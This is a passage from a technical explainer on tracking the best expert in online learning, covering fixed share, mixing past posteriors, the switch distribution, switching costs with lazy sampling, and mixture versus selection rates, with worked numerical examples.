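*Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) explains that fixed share avoids this difficulty through its choice of prior, meaning the sequences' starting weights. The prior corresponds to a simple random process. The first model is equally likely to be any of the K. After each round, the process stays with its current model with probability 1 − α, and otherwise moves to one of the others at random. A sequence with m changes therefore has the starting weight

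(1/K) × (α/(K − 1))ᵐ × (1 − α)ᵀ⁻¹⁻ᵐ.

The probability of the next model in a sequence depends only on the current model, so the learner can add together the weights of all sequences that use the same model in the coming round. This leaves K totals to update, one per model, which are exactly the weights of fixed share.

In *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, Koolen and de Rooij (2013) use such priors to describe many tracking methods, with a different prior for each method. Their guarantees hold for every sequence of outcomes, and they do not treat a prior as a belief about how the data arise. For example, if the models have a natural order, such as versions of one formula with a gradually rising coefficient, the prior can make a switch to a neighbouring model more likely than a switch to a distant one.

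### The tracking-regret bound

The proof of Hedge's guarantee also works for sequences. The starting weight 1/K becomes the starting weight of the sequence used as the benchmark. For losses between 0 and 1, the learner's tracking regret against any sequence with m changes is at most

(1/η)[ln K + m ln(K − 1) + m ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − m) ln(1/(1 − α))] + ηT/8.

Each part inside the brackets corresponds to something that the learner doesn't know in advance:

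- ln K is for the first model in the sequence, which could be any of the K.
- m ln(K − 1) is for the new model at each of the m changes.
- The last two terms are for the times of the changes. They are smallest when α = m/(T − 1), the actual rate of change, and then add up to at most m ln((T − 1)/m) + m.

The final term, ηT/8, is the same as in Hedge's guarantee.

For ten models, 1,000 rounds and five changes, the three parts are 2.3, 11.0 and 31.5, which add up to 44.8. Most of that total comes from not knowing when the changes happen. At the best learning rate, about 0.60, the tracking regret is at most 150, or 0.15 per round. Hedge's regret on the same data is at most 34, but only when measured against the best single model.

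Counting the sequences shows that these terms are hard to avoid. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* counts the sequences with exactly m changes by multiplying the number of ways to place the changes among the T − 1 gaps between rounds by K(K − 1)ᵐ, the number of ways to choose the models for each placement. In the example, this gives nearly five quintillion sequences. The logarithm of that number is 43.0, only slightly less than 44.8, so fixed share is almost as good as running Hedge on all these sequences separately, and it needs only ten weights.

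As with Hedge, the ηT/8 term disappears for some loss functions. With negative log-likelihood and η = 1, a learner who averages the probability forecasts has a tracking regret of at most 44.8 in this example. According to the same source, no method can guarantee a regret below the order of (m + 1) ln T for this class of losses. The number of changes must also be small compared with the number of rounds, since no learner can match a benchmark that may pick a new model every round.

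### Variable share

Fixed share redistributes weight even when the best model has zero loss. Variable share, also from Herbster and Warmuth, makes the redistribution depend on the losses. It redistributes a fraction 1 − (1 − α)^ℓ of the weight of a model with loss ℓ, which is 0 when ℓ = 0 and α when ℓ = 1.

In the two-model example, suppose the better model loses 0 per round and the worse one loses 1. Under variable share, the better model transfers none of its weight, so the worse model's weight shrinks towards zero and the permanent extra loss disappears. When B becomes the better model, A starts to lose 1 per round and immediately transfers 1% of its weight to B. B overtakes A after 9 rounds instead of 7.

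For losses between 0 and 1, Herbster and Warmuth prove a bound on the tracking regret of order m ln K + m ln(L/m), where L is the total loss of the best sequence. The bound no longer depends on the number of rounds, T. If the best sequence has a total loss of 50 over 1,000 rounds with five changes, L/m is 10, whereas T/m is 200. The advantage is small when even the best sequence often has high losses.

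The learner's own loss can also determine whether it shares weight. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, describe a version in which the learner adds up its losses, shares weight only when the total reaches 1, and then resets the total to zero.

### Returning to models that were good before

When the best model changes, the new one has often been the best before. For example, one model of electricity demand may do best every winter and another every summer. Fixed share does not use this pattern, because it treats a former leader the same as a model that has never done well.

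Bousquet and Warmuth solved this problem by changing where the shared weight goes. Their learner keeps 1 − α of the current weights and adds α times an average of its weights from earlier rounds. This method, called mixing past posteriors, gives more of the shared weight to models that did well before.

With 10,000 models and α = 0.01, spreading the shared weight evenly gives each model about one millionth of the total weight per round. If the shared weight is instead divided in proportion to each model's average past weight, a model that had nearly all the weight in a quarter of the past rounds receives about 0.0025, or 2,500 times as much. If η is 0.5 and the loss difference is 1 per round, the larger share lets that model recover about 16 rounds sooner. The simplest version stores only the current weights and the average of the past ones. A version that gives recent rounds more influence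 has better guarantees but needs more memory.

Bousquet and Warmuth tested the methods on 20,000 simulated models over 1,400 rounds. In each stretch of 200 rounds, one model had an expected squared error of 0.0075 and all the others had 0.083. Only three models led, in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. A learner without sharing gave its weight to the first model and stayed with it. Fixed share recovered after every change, with about the same extra loss each time. Mixing past posteriors recovered faster whenever a former leader returned. In a longer test, ten models took turns as leader in three identical cycles. Fixed share did slightly better in the first cycle, when every leader was new, but mixing past posteriors did better once the leaders repeated.

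In *Putting Bayes to sleep*, Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth compare ordinary sharing to a weak restart, because sharing mixes some of the starting weights back in. They call the use of past posteriors "rather peculiar" but efficient.

Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, explain the possible saving by counting sequences. If all m changes are among s of the K models, the smallest possible regret under logarithmic loss is of order

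s ln(K/s) + m ln s + m ln(T/m).

The learner has to identify the small group only once, and at each change it then chooses among the group's s models instead of all K. But in Bousquet and Warmuth's proven bound, the term for locating the changes appears about twice. For 10,000 rounds and 50 changes among three models, their basic bound is lower than fixed share's only if there are more than about 6,000 candidate models. The gains in their experiments were larger than this comparison suggests.

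Assos and colleagues also studied learners who choose from a continuous range, such as all possible values of d coefficients. For losses such as squared error, regret of order sd + m is possible, ignoring logarithmic factors, but the known method takes time that grows exponentially with d. Fast methods have regret of order dm because they relearn all the coefficients after every change. Assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of finding hidden patterns in random networks, they prove that no fast method can guarantee regret much less than m√d, even when only two settings recur. This obstacle does not arise with a finite list of models, as in the other examples here.

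### Choosing how much to share

The best α depends on the number of changes, which the learner seldom knows. Koolen and de Rooij note that with a poorly chosen α, the added regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the example with 1,000 rounds and five changes, the terms for locating the changes add up to 31.5 at the best α of 0.005. They rise to 38.5 if α is ten times too small and to 66.0 if it is ten times too large, so a learner in doubt should choose a low value.

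The learner can also reduce α over time. If α is 1/(t + 1) after round t, the terms for locating m changes add up to at most (m + 1) ln T, or 41.4 in the example. The learner doesn't need to know m or T, but it responds more slowly to late changes because α is only about 0.001 after 1,000 rounds.

Several methods learn α from the data. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* shows that under logarithmic loss, learning α adds no more loss than learning the bias of a coin from its tosses, an amount that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. His method needs memory proportional to the number of models times the number of rounds.

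*Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) runs several copies of fixed share, each with a different α, and combines them with Hedge. The learner is an investor who can follow a prediction, bet against it or choose a safe option. The bound is close to the bound for the best α on the list, plus two terms for combining the copies.

A single α still applies in quiet and turbulent periods alike. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (Hu, 2026) lets the learning rate, the fraction of weight shared and the models that receive it change from round to round. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, sets these after seeing each round's losses. In Hu's bound, each change of best model adds −ln ρ − ln q, where ρ is the fraction shared at the time and q is the proportion of it that goes to the new best model. Sharing equally among 100 models makes the second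 term ln 100, or about 4.6. If the transformer sends half of the shared weight to the new best model, that term is about 0.7.

In Hu's simulations, this method had the lowest average tracking regret in all seven types of changing data, and its advantage grew with the number of models. It also did best on a set of household electricity data, which Hu presents as a check on reproducibility rather than evidence of general success. The bound does not guarantee that the network will choose well. If q is tiny for the model that becomes best, the term can be much larger than with even sharing.

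### When complex models need time to learn

The best model can change even if the source of the data never does, because the models may still be learning and a simple model usually learns faster than a complex one. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes the ideal policy for this case as training every model on all the data and switching at the right times to whichever has learned most so far. The guarantees for follow-the-leader under a fixed source do not apply here, because they assume that each model's expected loss stays constant.

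Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (*Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, 2008) use Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray* to illustrate the problem. They compare two models that predict each character from the text before it. The first-order Markov chain uses only the previous character, and the second-order chain uses the previous two. Both estimate their probabilities as they go along. With an alphabet of 80 characters, the first-order chain has to learn what follows each of 80 characters, and the second-order chain has to learn what follows each of 6,400 pairs.

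Loss here is negative log-likelihood in bits. The first-order model predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. The second-order model predicted better after that, but its cumulative loss stayed higher until about character 310,000. Bayesian model averaging, which is Hedge with η = 1 when losses use natural logarithms, behaved like the first-order model until then, so for about 210,000 characters it followed the model that was predicting worse.

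Van Erven and colleagues call this the catch-up phenomenon. Their remedy, the switch distribution, takes a Bayesian average over sequences of models, with a prior on the number of changes, their times and the models used. One suitable prior gives a change at time t the probability 1/(t(t + 1)). A single change after 100,000 characters then adds about 33 bits to the loss. Specifying the number of changes and the two models adds about 6 more if each further change halves the prior probability, so the total is tiny compared with the 40,000 bits to be gained. In the experiment, the switch distribution began to behave like the second-order model almost as soon as that model became better.

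The algorithm resembles fixed share, with two differences. The shared fraction falls over time, and is 1/n after n observations with the prior above. Each model has two weights, one for sequences that may still change and one for sequences that have settled on that model permanently. If one model is best in the long run, the permanent weights let the learner settle on it, whereas fixed share with a constant α never fully settles.

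The method also works for a learner who must use one model at a time. In the book experiment, choosing the model with the highest weight under the switch distribution lost only a few bits more than averaging. Van Erven and colleagues had no proof that this holds in general.

#### What this means for AIC and BIC

AIC and BIC are standard criteria for choosing among statistical models. Both take the logarithm of the likelihood, which measures how well a model fits the data, and subtract a penalty for each parameter. The penalty is 1 for AIC and half the logarithm of the sample size for BIC, or about 3.5 for 1,000 observations.

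BIC is usually consistent, meaning that if one of the candidate models is true, the probability of choosing it approaches 1 as data accumulate. AIC often isn't, because it can keep choosing models with unnecessary parameters. But AIC often predicts better when the truth is more complex than any candidate and ever larger models become useful as the sample grows. Statisticians have long debated whether one method can have both advantages.

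Van Erven and colleagues attribute the slower learning of Bayesian methods, including BIC, to the catch-up phenomenon. Each time a more complex model becomes the better predictor, it first has to make up for its poor early record. They prove that the switch distribution is consistent under broad conditions and that it learns at the best possible rate in some problems where no candidate is exactly true.

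One of these problems is choosing the number of bars in a histogram that estimates a smooth distribution. With n observations, the total excess loss of the switch distribution grows like n^(1/3), which is the best possible order for the worst case. Earlier work suggests that Bayesian averaging has an extra factor of (ln n)^(2/3), or about 6 for a million observations, ignoring constants. Always using about n^(1/3) bars also gives the best order, but when the true distribution is flat and one bar is enough, this rule keeps adding bars, while the switch distribution eventually settles on one.

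Yang proved in 2005 that in some regression problems no method can be both consistent and optimal for prediction. Van Erven and colleagues suspect that their result is compatible with his because the two define optimal prediction differently. Their definition adds up the losses over a whole run of data from one fixed source, while Yang's considers each sample size separately, so the worst-case source can change with the sample size. If this explanation is right, the switch distribution resolves the conflict between consistency and optimal prediction for someone who makes predictions throughout the run, but not necessarily for someone who fits a model once, at a single sample size.

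Some Bayesians replied to van Erven and colleagues that the book experiment only shows what happens with bad models ("garbage in, garbage out"). The Bayesian average assigned a probability of at most 2 to the power −40,000 to any other method beating it by 40,000 bits. Such a result therefore means that the models or priors were wrong and the analyst should replace them. Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models are preferable and that Markov chains are crude models of English. But they argue that analysts often have to work with imperfect models and should use them as well as possible. This argument is strong for a forecaster who has to act tomorrow, but weaker for a scientist who has time to build a better model.

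### Telling a change from noise

The main objection to tracking is that a real change is hard to tell from bad luck when there is little data. Suppose two models have error rates of 30% and 35%, with independent errors, and the rates swap. Twenty rounds later, the model that is now worse still has about a 31% chance of having made fewer errors since the swap, not counting ties. After 100 rounds the chance is about 20%. A learner who reacts within seven rounds is therefore mostly reacting to noise.

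If the rates never swap, fixed share keeps discarding useful evidence. With η = 0.5 and α = 0.01, the worse model had 2.5% of the weight when the loss difference was 1 in every round. With error rates of 30% and 35%, the average difference is only 0.05, and sharing removes much of the evidence before it can build up. In a rough calculation that treats the logarithm of the weight ratio as a continuous random walk, the worse model has more than a third of the weight on average, however long the run, which adds about 18 errors per 1,000 rounds. Follow-the-leader would add about 4.4 errors in total, even over an unlimited run.

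Bousquet and Warmuth found a similar problem when changes came too quickly. In one experiment with 20,000 models, one model led for 200 rounds at a time, and another led for the 50 rounds in between. Fixed share did worse than a learner that shared nothing and in effect treated the short stretches as noise. In 50 rounds, a good model's weight relative to the others grew by a factor of only about 2,000, too little to make up for starting with less than a 20,000th of the total. Mixing past posteriors had the same difficulty at first, but it responded properly after five short stretches because the second model's past weight had accumulated.

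The guarantees are also weak when the best model changes often. With ten models, the tracking-regret bound is about 0.27 per round if the best model changes every 50 rounds and about 0.07 if it changes every 1,000. The COVID-19 case forecasts were closer to the 50-round example, since the best model could change within weeks. Responding faster to the scores might have helped, but it might also have given more weight to models that were briefly lucky.

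Tracking is therefore most useful when changes are rare and large compared with the noise, or when a complex model is steadily improving. It also helps to have information about a change from a source other than the losses. Hu's method can use such information, and a central bank could do the same by hand. If a new tax or a pandemic is likely to change which model works best, the bank can raise α for that quarter instead of waiting for the change to appear in the losses. Switching costs would be a reason to do this sparingly.

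## The case for switching rarely

A learner who reacts quickly to new results also changes models often, and the models' losses don't include the expense and disruption of each change. *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2018) gives the example of an investor who changes financial advisers. The investor may have to pay to cancel one contract and sign another, may have to reinvest the money, and may get a reputation that makes other advisers wary. A company that replaces a model in use may have to retrain staff or software, and its users may be confused when the same question gets a different answer. A statistical office that changes its forecasting model makes this year's figures harder to compare with last year's.

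The standard way to account for this is to add a charge c to the learner's loss whenever it uses a different model from the one it used in the previous round. The learner then tries to keep

regret + c × (number of switches)

as low as possible. The charge is in units of loss, so with c = 5 a switch is as bad as five complete failures. The best single model in hindsight never switches, so it pays no charges.

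Counting switches makes sense for a learner who uses one model at a time. A learner who averages the models with Hedge changes the weights slightly in almost every round, and the switching cost depends on the application. *Beyond Binary* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) penalizes each change by its size instead of counting changes. An investor who moves 2% of a portfolio from one fund to another pays a percentage fee on only that 2%, but would pay a fixed fee in full. A central bank that already runs all its models can probably change the weights in its average at no extra cost.

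### Waiting for a margin

The simplest way to switch less often is to require a margin m. The learner keeps its current model until another model's cumulative loss is lower by at least m.

Switching only when another model leads by more than a set margin works well on the alternating sequence, where follow-the-leader does badly. Neither model ever leads by more than ½, so a learner with any margin above ½ keeps the model it started with, and its regret is at most ½. Over 1,000 rounds, follow-the-leader switches 998 times and has a regret of nearly 500. If each switch adds 1 to the regret, its total is about 1,500.

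A margin also reduces switching caused by luck. If two models are equally good and a fair coin decides which one fails in each round, follow-the-leader switches about 12 times in 1,000 rounds. With a margin of 5, it switches about 2.5 times.

The drawback is that the learner switches late when a rival really is better. If the rival's loss is lower by d per round, the learner waits another m/d rounds after the rival has drawn level with the incumbent, and loses about m more than the rival while waiting. With a margin of m = 5, the wait is 5 rounds if d is 1 and 100 rounds if d is 0.05, but the extra loss is about 5 either way. A margin close to c is a natural starting point because waiting then adds about as much loss as the switch itself. After a real change in which model is better, the rival also needs time to make up the incumbent's old lead before this wait begins.

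A margin doesn't protect the learner from an opponent who can predict its next choice. Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, note that no deterministic rule can. With two models and a margin of 2, the opponent first gives the incumbent two losses of 1. The learner switches, and the opponent gives the new incumbent four losses of 1, which puts the other model 2 ahead and makes the learner switch again. If this continues for 1,000 rounds, the learner switches only 250 times but loses 1,000, while each model loses 500, so the learner's regret is 500.

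### Linking one random draw to the next

A learner can guard against such sequences by choosing at random, but drawing again every round makes it switch constantly. Geulen, Vöcking and Winkler, in *Regret Minimization for Online Buffering Problems Using the Weighted Majority Algorithm*, show that switching can cost money even when there is no fee for it. In their example, a buyer uses a quarter of a unit of a commodity at every step and can store one unit. The price alternates between 0 and 1. One strategy buys a full unit at the first step of every four-step cycle, and the other does so at the third. Both buy only when the price is 0, so neither pays anything.

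A buyer who picks one of these strategies by coin toss at each step has a 1/16 chance of missing all four free purchases in two successive cycles. If that happens, the store is empty throughout the second cycle, and the buyer pays ½ for what it needs at the two expensive steps. The average cost is therefore at least 1/32 per cycle, so regret grows in proportion to the number of steps even though both strategies are perfect.

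If the losses are fixed in advance, the learner's expected loss depends only on the probability of using each model in each round. The learner can therefore switch less often, with the same expected loss, by making each random choice of model depend on the previous one while keeping those probabilities the same.

#### Following the lazy leader

Follow-the-perturbed-leader gives each model a random head start. Kalai and Vempala note that the learner can draw the head starts once and keep them for the whole run.

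Suppose the head starts are exponentially distributed with mean 1/ε. The current leader is in front because its head start exceeds some value v, which depends on the other models. If it loses ℓ in the next round, it stays in front as long as its head start exceeds v + ℓ. An exponential variable that exceeds v also exceeds v + ℓ with probability exp(−εℓ), whatever v is. The chance of a switch is therefore at most εℓ, and the expected number of switches over a whole run is at most ε times the learner's expected loss. A smaller ε means larger head starts and fewer switches, but the learner may then stay longer with a model that only looks good because of its head start.

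Kalai and Vempala's follow-the-lazy-leader algorithm is meant for problems where even finding the leader takes a lot of work, such as choosing the best arrangement of a search tree. For each model, the learner places marks N units of cumulative loss apart, starting from a random point, and rounds the model's total up to the next mark. It looks for a new leader only when a total passes a mark. If N is 20, a model that loses 1 in a round passes a mark with probability 1/20. Rounding up to a randomly placed mark adds a random amount between 0 and N, so in any one round the learner chooses each model with the same probability as if it had added fresh noise to the totals.

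#### The shrinking dartboard

Geulen and colleagues adapted Hedge in a similar way. Their method works like a dartboard on which each model has an area equal to its weight before rescaling. The learner throws a dart and uses the model it hits. After each round, every model's area shrinks by the factor exp(−η × its loss). (They write the factor slightly differently.) If the dart is still inside its model's remaining area, the learner keeps that model. Otherwise, the learner throws again at what is left of the board.

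A surviving dart and a new one are each equally likely to be anywhere on the remaining board, so the probability of using each model is its share of the remaining area, which is its weight under Hedge. The learner throws again with probability at most η times its expected loss in that round. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) gives combined regret and switching charges of order √(T ln K) for both this method and follow-the-lazy-leader.

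With the dartboard, the learner makes some unnecessary throws. If all the models lose 1 in a round, their weights don't change, but every area shrinks, so the learner may have to throw again.

#### Lazy sampling

Lazy sampling avoids these unnecessary draws. Let pₜ(k) be the probability that Hedge gives to model k in round t. If the learner used model k in the previous round, it does the following:

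1. It keeps model k with probability min{1, pₜ(k)/pₜ₋₁(k)}. If the model's probability has risen or stayed the same, the learner always keeps it.
2. Otherwise, it draws a new model from those whose probability has risen, in proportion to how much each one rose.

Statisticians call this a maximal coupling of the two distributions. *Lazy OCO* (Sherman and Koren, 2021) uses the same idea for learners who choose from a continuous range.

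The second day of the rain forecasts, with η = 1, shows how the rule works:

| Model | Old probability | New probability | Chance of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.402 | 0.332 | 0.826 |
| B | 0.269 | 0.367 | 1 |
| C | 0.329 | 0.301 | 0.915 |

Only B's probability has risen, so a learner who leaves A or C always moves to B. The chance of having used A and leaving it is 0.402 − 0.332 = 0.070, and the corresponding chance for C is 0.028. The learner therefore switches with probability 0.070 + 0.028 = 0.098, which equals the rise in B's probability from 0.269 to 0.367. The probability of switching would be about 0.23 with the shrinking dartboard and 0.67 with an independent draw.

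### How many switches to expect

The probability of a switch under lazy sampling is the total probability lost by the models whose weights fell. This is the total variation distance between the old and new weights,

½ Σₖ |pₜ(k) − pₜ₋₁(k)|.

*Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) treats this as a standard result. No other way of linking the draws can switch less often while keeping the same probabilities. The expected number of switches over a run is the sum of these distances, which is also the total weight that a learner who averages the models would move. An investor who pays a percentage fee on every transfer therefore has the same expected cost with either approach.

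Hedge moves at most tanh(η/4) of the weight in one round, which is always less than η/4. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) uses the simpler limit, η/4, to bound the number of switches under lazy sampling.

The expected number of switches in T rounds is therefore at most ηT/4. At the learning rate recommended for Hedge, √(8 ln K/T), this equals √(T ln K/2), which is also the upper bound on regret. For ten models and 1,000 rounds, both bounds are about 34.

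If each switch costs c, the learner should use a lower learning rate. The expected total of regret and charges is at most

(ln K)/η + ηT/8 + cηT/4.

This is smallest at η = √(8 ln K/((1 + 2c)T)), where it equals √((1 + 2c)T ln K/2). The table gives the results for ten models and 1,000 rounds.

| Charge per switch | Learning rate | Limit on expected switches | Limit on expected regret plus charges |
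|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.136 | 34 | 34 |
| 1 | 0.078 | 20 | 59 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 7.4 | 155 |
| 100 | 0.0096 | 2.4 | 481 |

A constant charge thus multiplies the limit only by a constant, so the limit is still of order √(T ln K) and the total per round still goes to zero. Altschuler and Talwar report that for charges of at least 1 the best possible order is √(cT ln K), so no other method can do much better in the worst case. This result requires full feedback. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* that the total grows like T^(2/3) with bandit feedback, where a learner can compare two models only by moving between them.

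The guarantee is weaker for short runs. With ten models, 50 rounds and a charge of 2, the limit is about 17, or 0.34 per round. If the charge is above about 21, the limit is higher than 50, the most a learner could lose by picking one model at random and never switching.

### Redrawing at fixed intervals

A learner can also limit switching by dividing the run into blocks of b rounds. It draws a model independently from Hedge's weights at the start of each block and uses it until the block ends, so it switches at most T/b times. But each block then counts as a single round for Hedge, with a loss of up to b, which raises the upper bound on regret to √(bT ln K/2).

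Longer blocks reduce the charges but increase the regret. For ten models, 1,000 rounds and a charge of 1, the best block length is about 15, and the limit on regret plus charges is about 198, compared with 59 for lazy sampling. Over a million rounds, the limits are about 19,800 for blocks and 1,860 for lazy sampling. Nakamura and colleagues show that the limit for blocks is of order T^(2/3)(ln K)^(1/3) even with the best block length.

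Lazy sampling does better than drawing a model independently for each block because it switches only when the weights change. Two equally good models may have weights near one half for the whole run, and a learner who draws independently would then switch at about half the block boundaries for no benefit.

Sherman and Koren compare the methods at a given number of switches, S, over T rounds. Regret is of order T/√S with fixed blocks and T/S with the best randomised methods, as long as S is no more than about √T. For example, with ten models, 1,000 rounds and ten switches on average, Hedge with lazy sampling has a regret of at most about 63, while the limit with ten fixed blocks is about 339. The advantage of blocks is that the learner knows in advance when it may switch. A company that can install new software only once a quarter has to use them.

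The learner needs far fewer switches if the losses are independent draws from a fixed source. Sherman and Koren prove that a learner choosing from a continuous range can then switch only about ln T times, while its regret increases by a factor of only about ln T. Follow-the-leader also switches only finitely often in this setting if one model is best, so the randomised methods are most useful when the learner can't rely on a fixed source.

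### Limits that hold in almost every run

An average of 20 switches could mean 200 switches in one run out of ten and none in the others. This is a problem for anyone who has only one run and can't tolerate 200 switches.

Altschuler and Talwar gave the first methods that limit both regret and switches with high probability. For any chosen failure probability δ, both are at most a constant times √(T ln K ln(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. They also showed that the perturbed-leader method with a single set of head starts has no such guarantee.

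A method that switches rarely on average can still switch often in an unlucky run. To limit this, the learner stops the method once it has used a set number of switches and restarts it with new random numbers. Most runs last a long time, so the learner is unlikely to need many. The probability of needing more than ln(2/δ) runs is at most δ/2. Restarting at fixed times wouldn't be enough, because a single unlucky run could use far too many switches before the next restart.

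These guarantees are of little use for small samples. For one of the methods, the proven limit on switches over T rounds is 322√(T ln K ln(2/δ)), where K is the number of models and δ is the failure probability. With ten models and a failure probability of 5%, this limit exceeds the number of rounds until T reaches about 880,000. Altschuler and Talwar focused on how the limits grow, not on the constants, so actual runs may involve far fewer switches. The learner also has to choose δ in advance, and their paper left open whether one method can work for every δ at once.

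#### A fixed budget of switches

Some learners can't buy extra switches at any price. A contract may allow three changes of supplier, for example. Altschuler and Talwar introduced a model for this case, in which switches are free but the learner can make at most S of them. They found two ranges, ignoring logarithmic factors in T:

- If S is at least about √(T ln K), the best possible regret is of order √(T ln K), the same as with unlimited switches.
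- If S is smaller, the best possible regret is of order (T ln K)/S, until it reaches T. Halving the budget then doubles the regret.

For ten models and 1,000 rounds, √(T ln K) is about 48. A learner allowed all 999 possible switches would therefore gain little over one allowed about 50, apart from the factors these results leave out.

To prove that regret must rise when the switching budget S is small, Altschuler and Talwar divide the run into about S²/ln K long blocks. In each block, a coin toss for each model decides whether it loses 1 in every round or 0 in every round. The learner can see after one round which models are good for the rest of the block, but it has too few switches to act on this in most blocks. It therefore loses about half the time, except in the few blocks where it does switch. By chance, the best of the K models loses less than the learner, by an amount of order (T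 ln K)/S.

To stay within the budget, the learner can use one of the high-probability methods and stop switching if the budget runs out. An ordinary lazy method limits the number of switches only on average, so it might use up the budget early and leave the learner with a poor model.

### When the losses react to the learner

The main objection to lazy methods is that they make the learner predictable. All the guarantees above assume the losses don't depend on which model the learner has used. Altschuler and Talwar show that if an opponent can see the learner's past choices and switching has a cost, every method's total grows in proportion to T.

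A simple strategy for the opponent shows why. In each round, the opponent gives a loss of 1 to the model the learner used last time and 0 to the others. The learner either stays and loses 1, or switches and incurs the charge. With a charge of 1, the learner's total is at least T − 1 over T rounds. The K models' losses add up to about T, so the best model loses at most about T/K. With two models and 1,000 rounds, the learner's total is at least about 499 above the best model's loss.

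Without a penalty for switching, Hedge's guarantee holds even if the opponent reacts to the weights, so a learner who adds a penalty gives up some protection. This matters when using a model makes it perform worse, as can happen with investment strategies and spam filters. It doesn't matter for a weather office.

A learner who can average the models avoids the problem if the cost is proportional to the weight moved. The limit on how much weight Hedge moves per round holds whatever the opponent does, and the learner makes no random choice that the opponent could observe. Similarly, when the price functions in Geulen and colleagues' storage problem are suitably convex, the buyer purchases a weighted average of the amounts that the strategies recommend, and the guarantee holds even if prices react to earlier purchases.

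### Switching in computer networks and control systems

*Simultaneous Competitive and Regret Guarantees for TCP Acknowledgment* (Harada, Kawase and Sumita, 2026) uses the shrinking dartboard to decide when a computer should confirm that it has received data. Each confirmation costs 1 and covers all the packets that have arrived so far, but waiting packets also add to the cost. The learner follows one of several timing rules. When it switches, it may have packets waiting that the new rule has already confirmed, so it sends one extra confirmation to catch up. A switch therefore costs at most 1, and the standard theory applies.

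Nakamura and colleagues use lazy sampling to choose among controllers for a machine or other physical system. Each controller keeps the system stable when used alone, but switching often between two of them can make it unstable. The learner is given a model of the system, but not the disturbances in advance. After each step, it calculates the effect of the disturbance and simulates what every other controller would have done, so it gets full feedback.

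The method first uses lazy sampling to propose a controller. The learner adopts the proposal only if it has used the current controller for at least τ steps, which gives the effects of the last switch time to fade. For losses between 0 and 1, this minimum period adds τ per switch to the limit on regret. The expected regret is still of order √(T ln K), and the system stays within fixed bounds.

In simulations with four controllers and a minimum period of seven steps, the method had much lower regret than an existing method that uses only the active controller's cost. But versions without lazy sampling or without the minimum period did about as well in this test, so the improvement came mainly from the fuller feedback.

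A second test used costs designed to make two controllers repeatedly swap the lead, much like the alternating sequence. Without the minimum period, regret and the system's deviations were far larger. Nakamura and colleagues' experiments therefore clearly support a minimum period between switches, while the evidence for lazy sampling comes mainly from the theory.

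## Whether mixing predicts better than selecting from the same data

Many analysts use a fixed sample of n independent observations to settle on one prediction rule, then apply it to new cases, rather than predicting round by round. Following the leader here means choosing the model with the lowest total loss on the sample, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. The alternative is to mix the models' predictions, using weights calculated from the same sample.

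A rule's risk is its expected loss on a new observation. Its excess risk is its risk minus the risk of the best of the K models. A selector uses one of the K models, so its excess risk can't be negative, but a mixture can have a lower risk than any of them.

### What each approach can guarantee

Juditsky, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2008), in *Learning by Mirror Averaging*, proved that under squared loss every selector has cases in which its expected excess risk is at least a constant times √((ln K)/n). In the cases they use, one unknown model is better than all the others by an amount proportional to √((ln K)/n), which is too small for n observations to identify that model reliably. Choosing the leader never has an excess risk of a higher order than this, so no selector can do much better than choosing the leader in the worst case. A version of Hedge called mirror averaging has an expected excess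 risk of order (ln K)/n, the best possible order for any method.

For ten models, ignoring constants, the two rates are:

| Observations | Selecting, √((ln K)/n) | Mixing, (ln K)/n | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.303 | 0.092 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.152 | 0.023 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.0023 | 21 |

In *Sparse Estimation by Exponential Weighting*, Rigollet and Tsybakov (2012) proved the same contrast for regression with normally distributed noise, where the new cases have the same inputs as the sample. Their lower bound also applies to selectors that penalise complexity, such as AIC and BIC. With ten models, 100 observations and a noise standard deviation of 1, their upper bounds on the excess risk are 0.86 for the leader and 0.09 for exponential weighting. An analyst who favours one model from the start can give it a larger starting weight π, so that ln(1/π) replaces ln K in the comparison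 with that model. A starting weight of one half reduces this term from 2.3 to 0.7.

Some penalised selectors have guarantees of order (ln K)/n, or close to it, but only against a multiple of the best model's risk, such as 1.5 times. Such a guarantee is good if the best model is nearly perfect. If its risk is 0.2, the multiple alone allows an extra 0.1.

These results treat the models as fixed, for example because the analyst fitted them to other data. Rigollet and Tsybakov warn that using the same observations to fit and weight the models would generally cause overfitting, although it works for some types of linear regression. In other cases, the analyst can split the sample, which leaves fewer observations for both fitting and weighting.

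#### The algorithm and why it works

Mirror averaging goes through the sample one observation at a time:

1. The analyst starts with equal weights.
2. After each observation, the analyst updates the weights with Hedge, using a learning rate of 1/β.
3. At the end, the analyst averages the n sets of weights, from the equal weights at the start to those based on n − 1 observations, and uses this average for all new cases.

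For squared loss with predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1, β = 2 is large enough, and the expected excess risk is then at most 2(ln K)/n. The proof starts from Hedge's guarantee that, for such losses, the mixture's total loss on the sample is at most 2 ln K above the best model's. Each observation is independent of the weights Hedge uses to predict it, so the mixture's average loss on the sample equals, in expectation, the average risk of the n sets of weights. Because squared loss is convex, the averaged weights have a risk no higher than this average.

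### Two predictions and a nearly fair coin

A coin example shows why selecting predicts worse than mixing. Suppose the probability of heads is either ½ + 1/(2√n) or ½ − 1/(2√n), and the analyst doesn't know which. One model always predicts heads (1) and the other always predicts tails (0). With n = 100, the probability of heads is 0.55 or 0.45. If it is 0.55, the expected squared loss is 0.45 for the model that predicts heads and 0.55 for the other.

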